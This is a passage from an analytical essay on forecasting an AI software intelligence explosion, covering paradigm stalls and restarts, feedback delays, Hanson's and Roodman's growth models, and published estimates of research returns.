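If f falls close to zero without reaching it, software improves slowly through that stretch and speeds up afterward. Suppose two doublings that would normally take 4.5 months each happen at a tenth of that pace. Together they take seven and a half years, and then acceleration resumes as before. Observers at the time could not tell from the record of A whether the stall was permanent. Ord draws a similar conclusion about measured returns, arguing that values from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion because fast growth at higher levels can make up for slow growth now.

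Whether a new paradigm could end a stall depends on what caused it. Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what other methods could do with the same computing power. The available training data may lack the information needed for some skills, and flaws in the AI system that starts an explosion may halt the explosion early. A new approach could plausibly overcome any of these, but not the limits on what a perfect reasoner can work out or on how much energy one star supplies.

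### Generation time

An explosion also depends on what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long the feedback loop takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Rewriting the software through which a model uses tools can take seconds. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips takes decades.

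With a fixed generation time, A cannot become infinite at any date, because only a finite number of trips fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. If each trip takes three months and adds the square of the current level, a level of 2 becomes 6, then 42, then 1,806, then more than three million within a year. The smooth equation with the same rule, dA/dt = A², does reach infinity in finite time, because every improvement feeds back instantly.

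Reaching infinity at a finite date therefore requires the trips to shorten towards zero quickly enough. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, while trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, add up to an unlimited time even though they also shrink towards zero. The size of each improvement hardly matters, and can even shrink from trip to trip, provided that the total improvement keeps growing without limit.

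Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI systems took over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The automated researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the process reaches that limit after three and a half years, and speed then grows 16-fold a year.

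Ord thinks a limit of this kind is likely. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortened the generation time, settle into a fast exponential once that time could shrink no further, and then level off at a ceiling. Nothing in this sequence restarts growth after the ceiling, but a new paradigm could begin the sequence again.

### What a delay does to an explosion

Li and colleagues prove a matching result for the research equation. They assume that an improvement adds to research labour only after a deployment delay of D months, while the difficulty of further research depends on the newest software:

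dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × [k × A(t−D)]^λ

The proof becomes simple after a change of variable. Writing B for A^β turns the equation into

dB/dt = C × B(t−D)^r, where C is a constant.

For the next D months, the right-hand side depends only on values of B that are already in the past. These are finite, so B rises by a finite amount. The same argument applies to the following D months and to every later period of D months. A is therefore finite at every date, however large r is and however short the delay. The proof would fail if some improvements fed back instantly, but it extends to a version in which discoveries arrive at random.

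Growth is still fast without an explosion time. When r is above 1, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r every D months in the long run. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm, and so the number of times A has doubled, doubles about every 6.4 months.

The delay makes the early stages much slower, though. I solved the equation numerically with the exponents and present pace from the 17-month example. With a three-month delay, a 512-fold improvement takes about 31 months, compared with about 15 months without a delay. Reaching a million-fold improvement then takes only about 13 more months, even with the delay. A three-month delay would give governments and companies more than a year of extra warning, but little extra time later on.

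A new paradigm may bring its own delay, for instance if companies must train every system from scratch or wait for different chips. Under the long-run formula, a regime with an r of 2 and a one-year delay accelerates more slowly than one with an r of 1.39 and a three-month delay. Forecasting how a restart would unfold therefore requires the new generation time as well as the new r.

### Opportunities that run out and return

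Economists have studied stalls and restarts for decades, usually to explain long waves in technology and growth. In Olsson's *Technological Opportunity and Growth* (2005), technological opportunity can run out. Researchers make incremental innovations by combining existing ideas, and each one uses up some opportunity. Radical innovations replenish that opportunity.

A later paper by Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, reduces this account to two equations. With O for opportunity, C for the flow of incremental innovations and R for the flow of radical ones, they are

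- dA/dt = C
- dO/dt = R − C

Adding them shows that A + O changes only through radical innovation, so while researchers do purely incremental work, the sum is a fixed ceiling on A. A radical innovation raises this ceiling but leaves A unchanged. The technology level can therefore be flat either because researchers are preparing the next advance or because they have stopped looking for one, and observing A alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

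The trigger for renewal is economic. Olsson (2001) explains in *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?* that radical innovation is costly and risky, so it pays only once incremental work has nearly exhausted existing opportunities and pushed profits towards zero. According to Growiec and Schumacher, all researchers in the 2005 model work on the same type of innovation and then switch to the other type together, which produces bursts separated by slow periods.

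Growiec and Schumacher let radical and incremental innovation happen at once. Their model economy can still oscillate without random events, and the swings can fade, persist or grow. Opportunity is the second changing quantity that a restart needs. But if incremental innovation responds more strongly to opportunity than radical innovation does to existing knowledge, opportunity runs out and growth eventually stops.

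*Long Waves and Short Waves* (Jovanovic and Rob, 1990) describes a similar choice between seeking a major discovery and refining old ones. In its model, the prospects for worthwhile refinement run out, and the search for something new resumes when it looks better than refinement, given their relative costs. According to the summary in *Research Cycles* (Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, 2006), the searcher explores either a known or an unknown dimension of technology, and cycles appear only for a middle range of the model's parameters. Outside that range, the searcher would probably stick mostly to one activity.

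In Bramoullé and Saint-Paul's model of academic research, invention can either settle at a steady rate or stop and start, depending on how much labour new fields attract. Scientists either write papers in existing fields, where returns fall as papers accumulate, or invent new fields. New fields attract labour in the next period, which leaves less for further invention. If half of all labour goes into invention at first, and each unit of it draws half a unit into the new fields, the share going into invention soon settles at two thirds. If each unit draws one and a half units instead, the share swings from 50% to 25%, 63%, 6% and 91%, and then falls to zero. Everyone then works in existing fields until returns there drop far enough to make invention attractive again. Exciting new fields are therefore more likely to produce a stop-and-start pattern, because they absorb the people who would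 otherwise have looked for the next ones.

The least optimistic result is in *Social Learning and Innovation Cycles* (Garfagnini and Strulovici, 2012). In its model, technologies lie along a line, and neighbours tend to perform similarly. Radical innovation means trying a technology beyond the furthest point explored, at a cost that rises with the distance. Sooner or later an attempt fails badly. The next generation would have to leap far past the failure to find anything better than the best existing technology, so it makes small improvements instead. These reveal nothing new about the unexplored region, so later generations have no more reason to attempt the leap than it did. With probability 1, radical innovation ends permanently after finitely many cycles.

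The stall depends on decision-makers caring only about the near future. A generation that valued what later generations would learn could end it. An AI company racing its competitors might well behave like the short-sighted generations, so publicly funded research could matter more during a stall than during a boom.

Restarts may also come in groups. In *Technology Life-Cycles and Endogenous Growth* (Iyigun, 2000), a new technology is inefficient until people gain experience with it, so another invention can replace it more easily early on. Inventions therefore cluster, but chance can also produce long periods with neither inventions nor improvements. All of these models describe whole economies or academic fields, where waves last decades, so they are better evidence about what can cause a restart than about the timing of any restart in AI.

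### How long would a stall last?

Suppose software doubles nine times after full automation, then stops improving because its paradigm is exhausted. By then the automated workforce is 512 times its starting size. Suppose also that today's researchers would need ten years to find the next paradigm. The length of the stall depends on how much adding researchers speeds up the search.

| Search speed rises as labour to the power | Speed relative to today | Length of the stall |
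|---|---|---|
| 0 (calendar time only) | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.15 | 2.5 times | 3.9 years |
| 0.3 | 6.5 times | 18 months |
| 0.6 | 42 times | 12 weeks |
| 1 (in proportion) | 512 times | 1 week |

The three middle values are the low, median and high exponents that Davidson and Houlden use for parallel research labour. If discovery happens at random with a constant chance per month, the stall lengths are averages, and in the 18-month case one stall in twenty would last more than four and a half years.

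The arrival of the next paradigm could also depend on progress itself, as in the switching model, where each doubling brings a new draw. This assumption may be reasonable while software is improving, since improvements can reveal new approaches. But during a complete stall there are no doublings, so the next paradigm would never arrive. Such a model can therefore describe a slowdown, but not a recovery from a complete stall.

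The table also assumes that the search starts when the stall does, as it roughly would if companies behaved like the firms in Olsson's 2001 paper. Suppose instead that the search requires a fixed amount of work, equal to ten years of today's search effort, and that the automated researchers start it on the first day of the 17-month example. If search speed is proportional to labour, they finish in about month 15 and there is no stall. If search speed is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.3, they complete about three years' worth of the search before the stall begins, and the stall shortens from 18 months to 13.

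Moving a tenth of the workforce to an early search for the next paradigm would slow current progress by only about 3%, if the speed of both kinds of work scales with the number of workers to the power 0.3 and we ignore the hardware each would use. That tenth would search half as fast as the whole workforce. But moving an ever larger share as software improves could turn the explosion into exponential growth. Li and colleagues calculate that this happens if the share taken from ordinary AI research reaches 47% at ten times the starting software level and 85% at a thousand times. Their examples of other uses are safety and oversight, but the same arithmetic applies to a search for the next paradigm.

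### Which exponent fits when hardware is fixed?

*Is the Long Wave Getting Shorter?* (Dowling, 2003) makes the chance of finding a new leading technology proportional to research labour and its productivity, as in the one-week case. Productivity rises as knowledge accumulates, so each wave is on average shorter than the last, unless new technologies offer ever more room for improvement. In Olsson's 2005 model, a larger research workforce also brings more frequent paradigm shifts, though its effect on short-run growth is ambiguous.

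*Search Speed and Theory Discovery* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Pignataro, 2024) models firms that use up the ideas within one approach and then look for another. In the model, faster search exhausts an approach sooner, so firms move resources to exploration earlier. Among US public companies with patents between 1980 and 2021, those that work through familiar areas faster also tend to patent across a wider range of technologies. This is only a correlation, and a new patent category is a much smaller step than a new AI paradigm, but it is some evidence against a pure calendar-time rule.

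None of this settles what happens when research labour grows 512-fold and hardware stays fixed. More researchers would propose more candidate paradigms, many of them duplicates, but would have to test them on the same computers. If each serious test requires a large training run, hardware limits the search and the exponent could be well below 0.3. If small experiments or mathematical arguments can rule out most candidates, the exponent could be much higher.

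Better software also helps with testing, because the same hardware can run more experiments. But some of those gains may be useless for a different kind of system. Dowling similarly assumes that knowledge of a technology helps more with improving that technology than with developing another.

A one-week stall seems implausible for any paradigm that relies on large training runs, because even if someone had the right idea on the first day, the stall would last at least until the first system was trained. A ten-year stall seems too long unless the stalled AI systems lack some ability that the search requires, in which case having 512 times as many of them might add little to the work of human researchers. The range from about three months to four years looks reasonable, though it depends on exponents that Davidson and Houlden largely guessed.

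### A sharp takeoff from a different paradigm

In his essay *Foom & Doom* (2025), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that superintelligence will come from a paradigm that has yet to arrive, a learning algorithm more like the one in the human brain, rather than from language models. He takes the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists and can run on modest resources. He expects AI based on it to need far less computing power than today's approach. He guesses that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research.

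A team of 60 could do that much work in six months, so the takeoff would be sharp even if AI systems contributed nothing to the research. In the terms used here, Byrnes predicts an enormous rise in A soon after a paradigm change, and no one could predict that rise by measuring r for language models.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, made the best-known case for gradual change in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because many people work on a very valuable technology and they find the weaker versions first. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where large profits are at stake, but cites wheeled suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions as exceptions. Neither example involved an industry already spending heavily on the problem, as AI companies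 are now. But nearly all of that spending goes to one approach, so a different one could remain neglected.

Others expect the current paradigm to be enough, at least to automate AI research. Shah and colleagues see no competitive alternative to it, and Kokotajlo expects AI to gain any missing abilities soon after research accelerates. METR's list of methods that companies have scaled up one after another suggests a third possibility, in which new methods replace old ones so regularly that nobody notices a stall.

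Language models have achieved a great deal since Byrnes wrote. Li and colleagues recount that in September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, with a version that a computer can check, that smooth three-dimensional fluid flows governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. Results like this make it hard to argue that language models cannot do original research. They are less informative about work whose quality is hard to check. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks with verifiable answers, and that performance may level off where no such answers exist.

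Searching for a new paradigm takes judgement about which direction to pursue, but researchers can check whether a new training method beats the old one on a given test. So even if Byrnes is right that language models will never become superintelligent, they could still find the method that produces superintelligence.

His claim about computing power also matters for the stall. If the next paradigm needs little hardware, automated researchers can test many versions of it at once, so search speed would rise almost in proportion to labour. The stall would be short, and the restart could be very abrupt because researchers could quickly turn the first working version into much better ones. If the next paradigm needs huge training runs, the shortage of hardware would prolong the stall and slow the restart.

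## Hanson's forecast from a sequence of growth modes

The history of AI research is too short to show how growth behaves over many regimes. World economic history is much longer and includes at least two great accelerations, which came with the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) treated this history as a series of separate regimes and used the jumps between them to forecast another. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a single accelerating law to much the same record. Both projections allow for enormous growth around the middle of this century, but they differ greatly on the years before it.

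### Three modes and a formula to join them

The figures here come from Hanson's May 2000 revision of the paper, which uses 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred ancient output from ancient population. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with population estimates of ten thousand around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC.

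His simplest model adds several exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate. A fast-growing term can start out tiny and still overtake the rest. With four terms, the average error is 1.8%. The best single hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case 2004, has an average error of 10%. But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious period of history. It seems to be there only because a plain sum makes the industrial transition too abrupt.

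Hanson therefore preferred a formula that lets a transition be sudden or gradual:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

In this formula, x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a measures how easily one substitutes for the other. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. If a is very large, output follows whichever mode is bigger, so growth changes pace abruptly. If a is close to 0, the change takes a long time. Three modes combined with this formula fit the data slightly better than a plain sum of four. The table also includes the growth of animal brains, which Hanson used as an earlier mode for comparison.

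| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to the mode before | Doublings it produced | Value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 | – |
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

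Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, which may explain why the transition from hunting to farming was sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, so the transition to industry is slow. In 2000 the world economy still took about 15 years to double, and in the model, industry would not overtake the older economy until 2020.

### The next mode

To project a fourth economic mode, Hanson assumes that the number of times output doubles before the next mode arrives, and the number of times the doubling time halves when it does, each follow the same distribution at every transition. In this switching model, a new mode's arrival depends on how much the economy has grown rather than how much time has passed. Hanson suggests that a new mode may require an economy of some minimum size, or that a bigger economy may have more chances to discover one.

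Applying the three past jumps in growth rate to a doubling time of 6.3 years gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The date of the next jump depends on which earlier mode industry resembles and on how one counts its doublings.

| What Hanson counts | If industry lasts like farming | Like hunting | Like brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All growth in output due to industry | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
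| Industry's own doublings while it dominates | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

Two of the six dates had already passed when he wrote. He also sketched how a transition might unfold if it first became noticeable in 2041. In that year the growth rate would be only 6% higher than before, so 4% growth would become about 4.2%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

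Earlier signs might exist in small parts of the economy that already grow at the new pace. For instance, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

### How much rests on three jumps

The close agreement among the three doubling times, which makes the forecast look precise, depends on the formula. Hanson's sum of four exponentials gives next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he had given a range of one month to four years.

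Even with the preferred formula, three cases are weak evidence about a fourth. If the number of halvings follows a normal distribution, a standard 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from three days to eight weeks. However, brain size is not economic output, and excluding it leaves only two jumps. The interval then runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years, which means the next mode could be slower than the present one.

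The oldest data are also doubtful, and the hunting mode's doubling time is used in two of the three ratios. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) found an apparent error in the source for the estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC. The population density and land area in that source multiply to 9.65 million. If that total is right, the population around 750,000 BC was larger than the roughly four million Roodman uses for 10,000 BC, and the steady growth of the hunting mode disappears. The figure of ten thousand people comes from genetic evidence about the size of a breeding population, which may be much smaller than the number of people alive.

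Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials then predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060. These are respectable results, but industry was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the models can extrapolate a transition that has already begun, which is much easier than predicting one in advance.

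Hanson's preferred values imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but Roodman reports that it doubled. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because De Long's figures include extra growth for better and more varied goods. Adding this extra growth at the same rate would raise the actual increase to about 2.3-fold, which is still below the forecast.

### One law with random shocks

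Roodman's model has no separate modes. Leaving out some technical detail, it is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ allows for decay. The exponent B measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy, so it plays the same role as λ − β in the research equation. Growth accelerates if B is above 0.

The shocks have lasting effects. An early invention makes the economy larger, which speeds up later growth, while a plague shrinks the economy and slows it. Roodman chose the size of the shocks so that a change of variable turns the equation into one that financial economists had already solved. This makes the model easy to fit to data with uneven gaps, but it ties the size of the shocks to B, so the fit may misjudge how random history has been.

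His preferred data run from 10,000 BC, when output was about $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. From these data, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Without decay or shocks, each doubling would take about 68% as long as the last, which is a faster acceleration than the 76% Chan and colleagues use for AI software. The median explosion time is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

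The model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that no explosion ever happens. This probability is conditional on the model being right, and the chance that the model is wrong is much larger. Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC vary far more. One of the 20 that Roodman plots explodes by 3000 BC, and others have not exploded by AD 5000.

The projected date also depends on the data used. Roodman gets a median of 2041 after adding three estimates from before 10,000 BC. Stopping the preferred series in 2000 gives 2031, so the next 19 years of data made the projected date 16 years later. It has probably moved later since then, because the power law Roodman draws through the data implies growth of almost 9% a year by 2026, and the world economy has grown much more slowly.

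Roodman checked the model by refitting it at each date to earlier data only. If growth followed a single law with independent shocks, actual output would fall evenly across the range of simulated outcomes, with no pattern over time. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of outcomes simulated from data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the preceding growth. The four values since 1990 were all low in the simulated range. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies. Such runs of errors would be expected if growth had changed regime.

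He does not expect infinite output either. The model ignores natural resources, for example, and when he included a resource that economic activity depletes in a related model, a simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes more broadly that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable and could either explode or collapse.

### Can old data separate a curve from a staircase?

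Averaged over several eras, Hanson's modes and Roodman's law show a similar relationship between output and growth. In Hanson's fit, farming multiplied the growth rate by about 2^7.9 after 8.9 doublings of output, and industry multiplied it by about 2^7.2 after another 7.6 doublings. On average, the growth rate therefore almost doubled with each doubling of output, as if B were about 0.9. The two models differ on whether the growth rate rose gradually within each era or only at the transitions, so the evidence to decide between them has to come from the farming era.

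In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined that evidence and found very little. The economist Michael Kremer had argued in 1993 that population growth rose in proportion to population over most of history. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

Garfinkel nevertheless fitted an equation like Roodman's, without the decay term, to the population estimates. Using data up to 1700, he got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes 0, the value for exponential growth, and reaches almost to Roodman's 0.55 for output. The exponent became clearly positive only when he added data from about 1750 onwards. Giving longer intervals more weight made it positive earlier, but mostly because of one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC.

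Fitting the whole record at once does not show whether growth accelerated smoothly or came in separate modes. Garfinkel points out that an economy with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also give a positive exponent. Archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dating mostly show bursts of population growth around the start of intensive farming, often followed by stagnation or decline. This pattern looks more like separate modes, though Garfinkel gave about a one in three chance that the data were uninformative.

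Paul Christiano replied that bad data are a reason to fall back on prior beliefs, which should favour continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters than three exponentials. He also showed that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if the AD 1 estimate is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it about 100-fold over the earlier period, which is plausible, so growth need not have accelerated.

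Garfinkel leaned towards a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, partly because most economic historians do. The revolution began in Britain, while China had roughly 30 times as many people but made little technical progress then, which is hard to explain if larger populations produce faster growth. Christiano thought China might have followed within a few centuries anyway, which is a short delay on the timescale of these models.

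Some of the dispute is about how often accelerations arrive. Christiano expects a chance of acceleration with each doubling of output, whereas Garfinkel's regressions give every year similar weight. In Roodman's data, the two centuries since 1820 contain 43% of the doublings since 10,000 BC but under 2% of the years. Counting by doublings therefore gives modern history, including the recent decades without acceleration, much more weight than counting by years.

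In the same discussion, Roodman accepted that growth may come in episodes but objected that nothing in Hanson's model explains why. Read literally, the model implies that the seeds of every later revolution existed two million years ago and took different lengths of time to grow large enough to notice. Roodman asked whether there was an elegant way to simulate acceleration that is both episodic and random. A switching model is one possible answer, as are the models in which radical innovation renews exhausted opportunities.

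Later writers have mostly left the question open. *A note on historical economic growth* treats as undisputed only that growth in the modern era has been fast and that the era has been short. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* includes an "ignorance perspective", which does not rely on any detailed theory of past growth but gives some probability to explosive growth because growth has sped up before. Shah and colleagues still cite Hanson to support the possibility of explosive growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that stagnation, cycles and roughly linear progress are possible too.

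### Different futures from the same record

These accounts disagree most about what a period of steady growth implies. Under Roodman's law, the growth rate should rise noticeably from decade to decade, so each decade of steady growth is evidence against an explosion, or at least for a later one. Under Hanson's, the growth rate within a mature mode stays constant until the next transition, so a decade of steady growth is only weak evidence about when that transition will come. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, steady growth is normal.

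A model with separate growth modes can still have an explosion time, as Roodman pointed out. Suppose each mode lasts eight doublings and the next is 150 times as fast. A mode with a two-week doubling time would then end after about four months, and the next would double output roughly every two hours. That mode and all later ones would together take less than a day. Hanson thought an infinite series of modes unreasonable and expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

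The most important difference for AI software is that Hanson's modes change the speed of growth, not the returns parameter. Growth is exponential within a mature mode, so the equivalent r is exactly 1. Across modes, growth accelerates as if λ − β were about 0.9. If β is 1, that means an r of about 1.9. If AI paradigms behaved like this, researchers could measure r perfectly within one paradigm, find no acceleration, and still miss an explosive long-run trend.

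This would require the jumps between AI paradigms to be similar in size on a single scale of software quality, and their timing to depend on progress or research effort. Neither condition is obviously true. Automated researchers might find paradigms unlike any that people have found, in which case past jumps would be a poor guide to the next.

The feedback loop would have to be similar as well. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas. Over the last century or so, people in most of the world have had fewer children as they became richer, which weakened the loop and may explain some of the recent slowdown. In AI research, the loop closes only with full automation, so the long acceleration before 1900 is a better guide to AI progress after full automation than to AI progress now.

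A new paradigm may arrive more abruptly if it replaces the old one than if it builds on it. An approach that made language models obsolete could take over as abruptly as farming did. One that built on them, as training models to reason has done, would probably resemble the arrival of industry, with growth rising over a long transition that gave observers more warning.

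## Estimates of returns from short records

Published estimates of r for AI research come from records of 4 to 11 years, whereas economic historians have thousands of years of rough data. Most of the estimates are somewhat above 1. Nearly all of them use only the average growth rate over the whole record, which cannot show whether r was falling during that period or whether a single paradigm change produced most of the progress.

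### Dividing one growth rate by another

An estimate of returns requires measures of the software level and of research input. Researchers usually measure the software level by training efficiency. If this year's methods need a third of last year's computation to reach the same performance, the software level has tripled. Researchers usually measure input by counting the people who publish on the subject, or their papers.

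The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and shows that it can be far off. The paper's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year. The naive method therefore gives an r of 2.4. A statistical model of the full record, which includes 255 measurements of efficiency, gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

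The naive method fails here because it assumes that the field has already reached its long-run growth rate. With an r of 0.83 and input growing by 23% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by about 19% a year. Stockfish was improving almost three times as fast, a pace that would slow even if r stayed constant. If the number of tests had not grown at all, the naive method would have given an infinite r.

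Few fields have such detailed records. For four others, Erdil and colleagues had only an average doubling time for software, which they compared with the number of authors publishing in each field.

| Field | Years | Software doubling time | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
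| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Each row uses a single data point. Erdil and colleagues started from very loose assumptions, which put r between 0.03 and 37 with 90% probability, and then updated them on the one growth rate. This narrows the range a great deal, but one data point is not enough to test whether the research equation fits the field at all. Some of the data points are also weak. For example, the two-year doubling time for logic solvers combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

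*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion article from Epoch AI, gives more weight to chess than to the other fields because chess has the best data. It concludes that the evidence for an explosion from software alone is not strong.

### From 1.2 to 1.9, or below 1

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same method to three AI fields, adding language models. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Chan and colleagues used these estimates in their 17-month calculation.

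The input measure is a weak point. Ho and Whitfill describe it as the number of papers, and Chan and colleagues as the number of unique authors. Either count misses ideas from neighbouring fields. The Transformer, for example, uses a type of connection between layers that computer vision researchers had popularised. A narrow count also tends to grow fast in a young field because it starts from almost nothing, which lowers the estimate of r. In the 2024 study, the figures for computer vision imply that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. If the number of people contributing useful ideas had doubled only every two years, r would have been about 2.7 instead of 1.4.

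Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that avoids counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, they estimate, OpenAI's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models tripled each year. They give computation about two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending. In continuous growth rates, r is then

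1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of returns apply when labour and computation grow together. In a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, and it has a third of the weight, so they divide all their estimates by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to 0.63, and the estimate of 0.96 falls to 0.32. Even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

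The division by three assumes that more labour can always make up for some missing computation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour and computation replace each other easily. The other version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Labour and computation are then nearly useless without each other, and fixed hardware would prevent an explosion whatever the value of λ/β. The same data fit both versions, so whether fixed hardware would prevent an explosion depends on an assumption about experiments that nobody has tested properly.

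### Why λ comes out above 1

λ averages 1.40 across the three fields, which is above the usual cap of 1, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic.

The most likely explanation is that, as Tadepalli observed, such data can determine only the ratio of λ to β. In the 2024 study, the 90% interval for λ in computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.02, and the interval for β is nearly as wide. The highest value in each of these intervals is about 20 times the lowest, while the highest value for r is only three times the lowest. The starting assumptions gave both exponents a median of 1, so when the growth rates imply a ratio of about 1.4, the method leaves β near 1 and raises λ to about 1.4. If the method had capped λ at 1, the same r would have required a β of 0.72 or less.

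A longer record does not necessarily help. Erdil and colleagues also examined 67 years of US productivity data. Because productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step, those data provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

The choice of λ affects forecasts even if r is exactly right. The table repeats Chan and colleagues' calculation with the same r of 1.39 and first doubling of 4.5 months.

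| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 37 months |

The last row uses Forethought's median for λ. Replacing an unrealistic λ with this plausible one more than doubles the time, with no change in the returns parameter.

### How a young regime misleads

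A more serious problem arises if r falls as a paradigm ages. Suppose r starts at 2.0 and drops by 0.1 with each doubling of software. Over the first five doublings, r is 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6. Each doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative research, so the five together take 2.795. An observer who divides 5 by 2.795 gets an r of 1.79.

The estimate of 1.79 is correct as an average of the past. But r has fallen to 1.5 by the time the observer calculates that average, and r is 1.0 after the tenth doubling.

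Suppose full automation arrives after the fifth doubling, the next doubling takes 4.5 months, and β is 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Actual r | Length if r stayed at 1.79 | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 137 days | 137 days |
| 7 | 1.4 | 79 days | 97 days |
| 8 | 1.3 | 46 days | 73 days |
| 9 | 1.2 | 27 days | 60 days |
| 10 | 1.1 | 15 days | 52 days |
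| 11 | 1.0 | 9 days | 48 days |
| 12 | 0.9 | 5 days | 48 days |
| 17 | 0.4 | 8 hours | 137 days |

The forecast puts the explosion time in month 11. By then, software has in fact completed three doublings and begun a fourth. Progress accelerates to nearly three times its starting pace, then slows.

If cumulative research doubled every 18 months before automation, the first software doubling would have taken 9 months and the fifth just over 11. An observer with exact dates for all five doublings would see the slowdown, but real measurements are much rougher. One leading estimate of software progress in language models has a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A study that has only the average growth rate cannot detect the slowdown.

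Five doublings is also a realistic length for a record. The four-year record for reinforcement learning contains 4.4 doublings, at one every 11 months. Narrow author counts grow fast in young fields, which lowers estimates and may offset part of this bias, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

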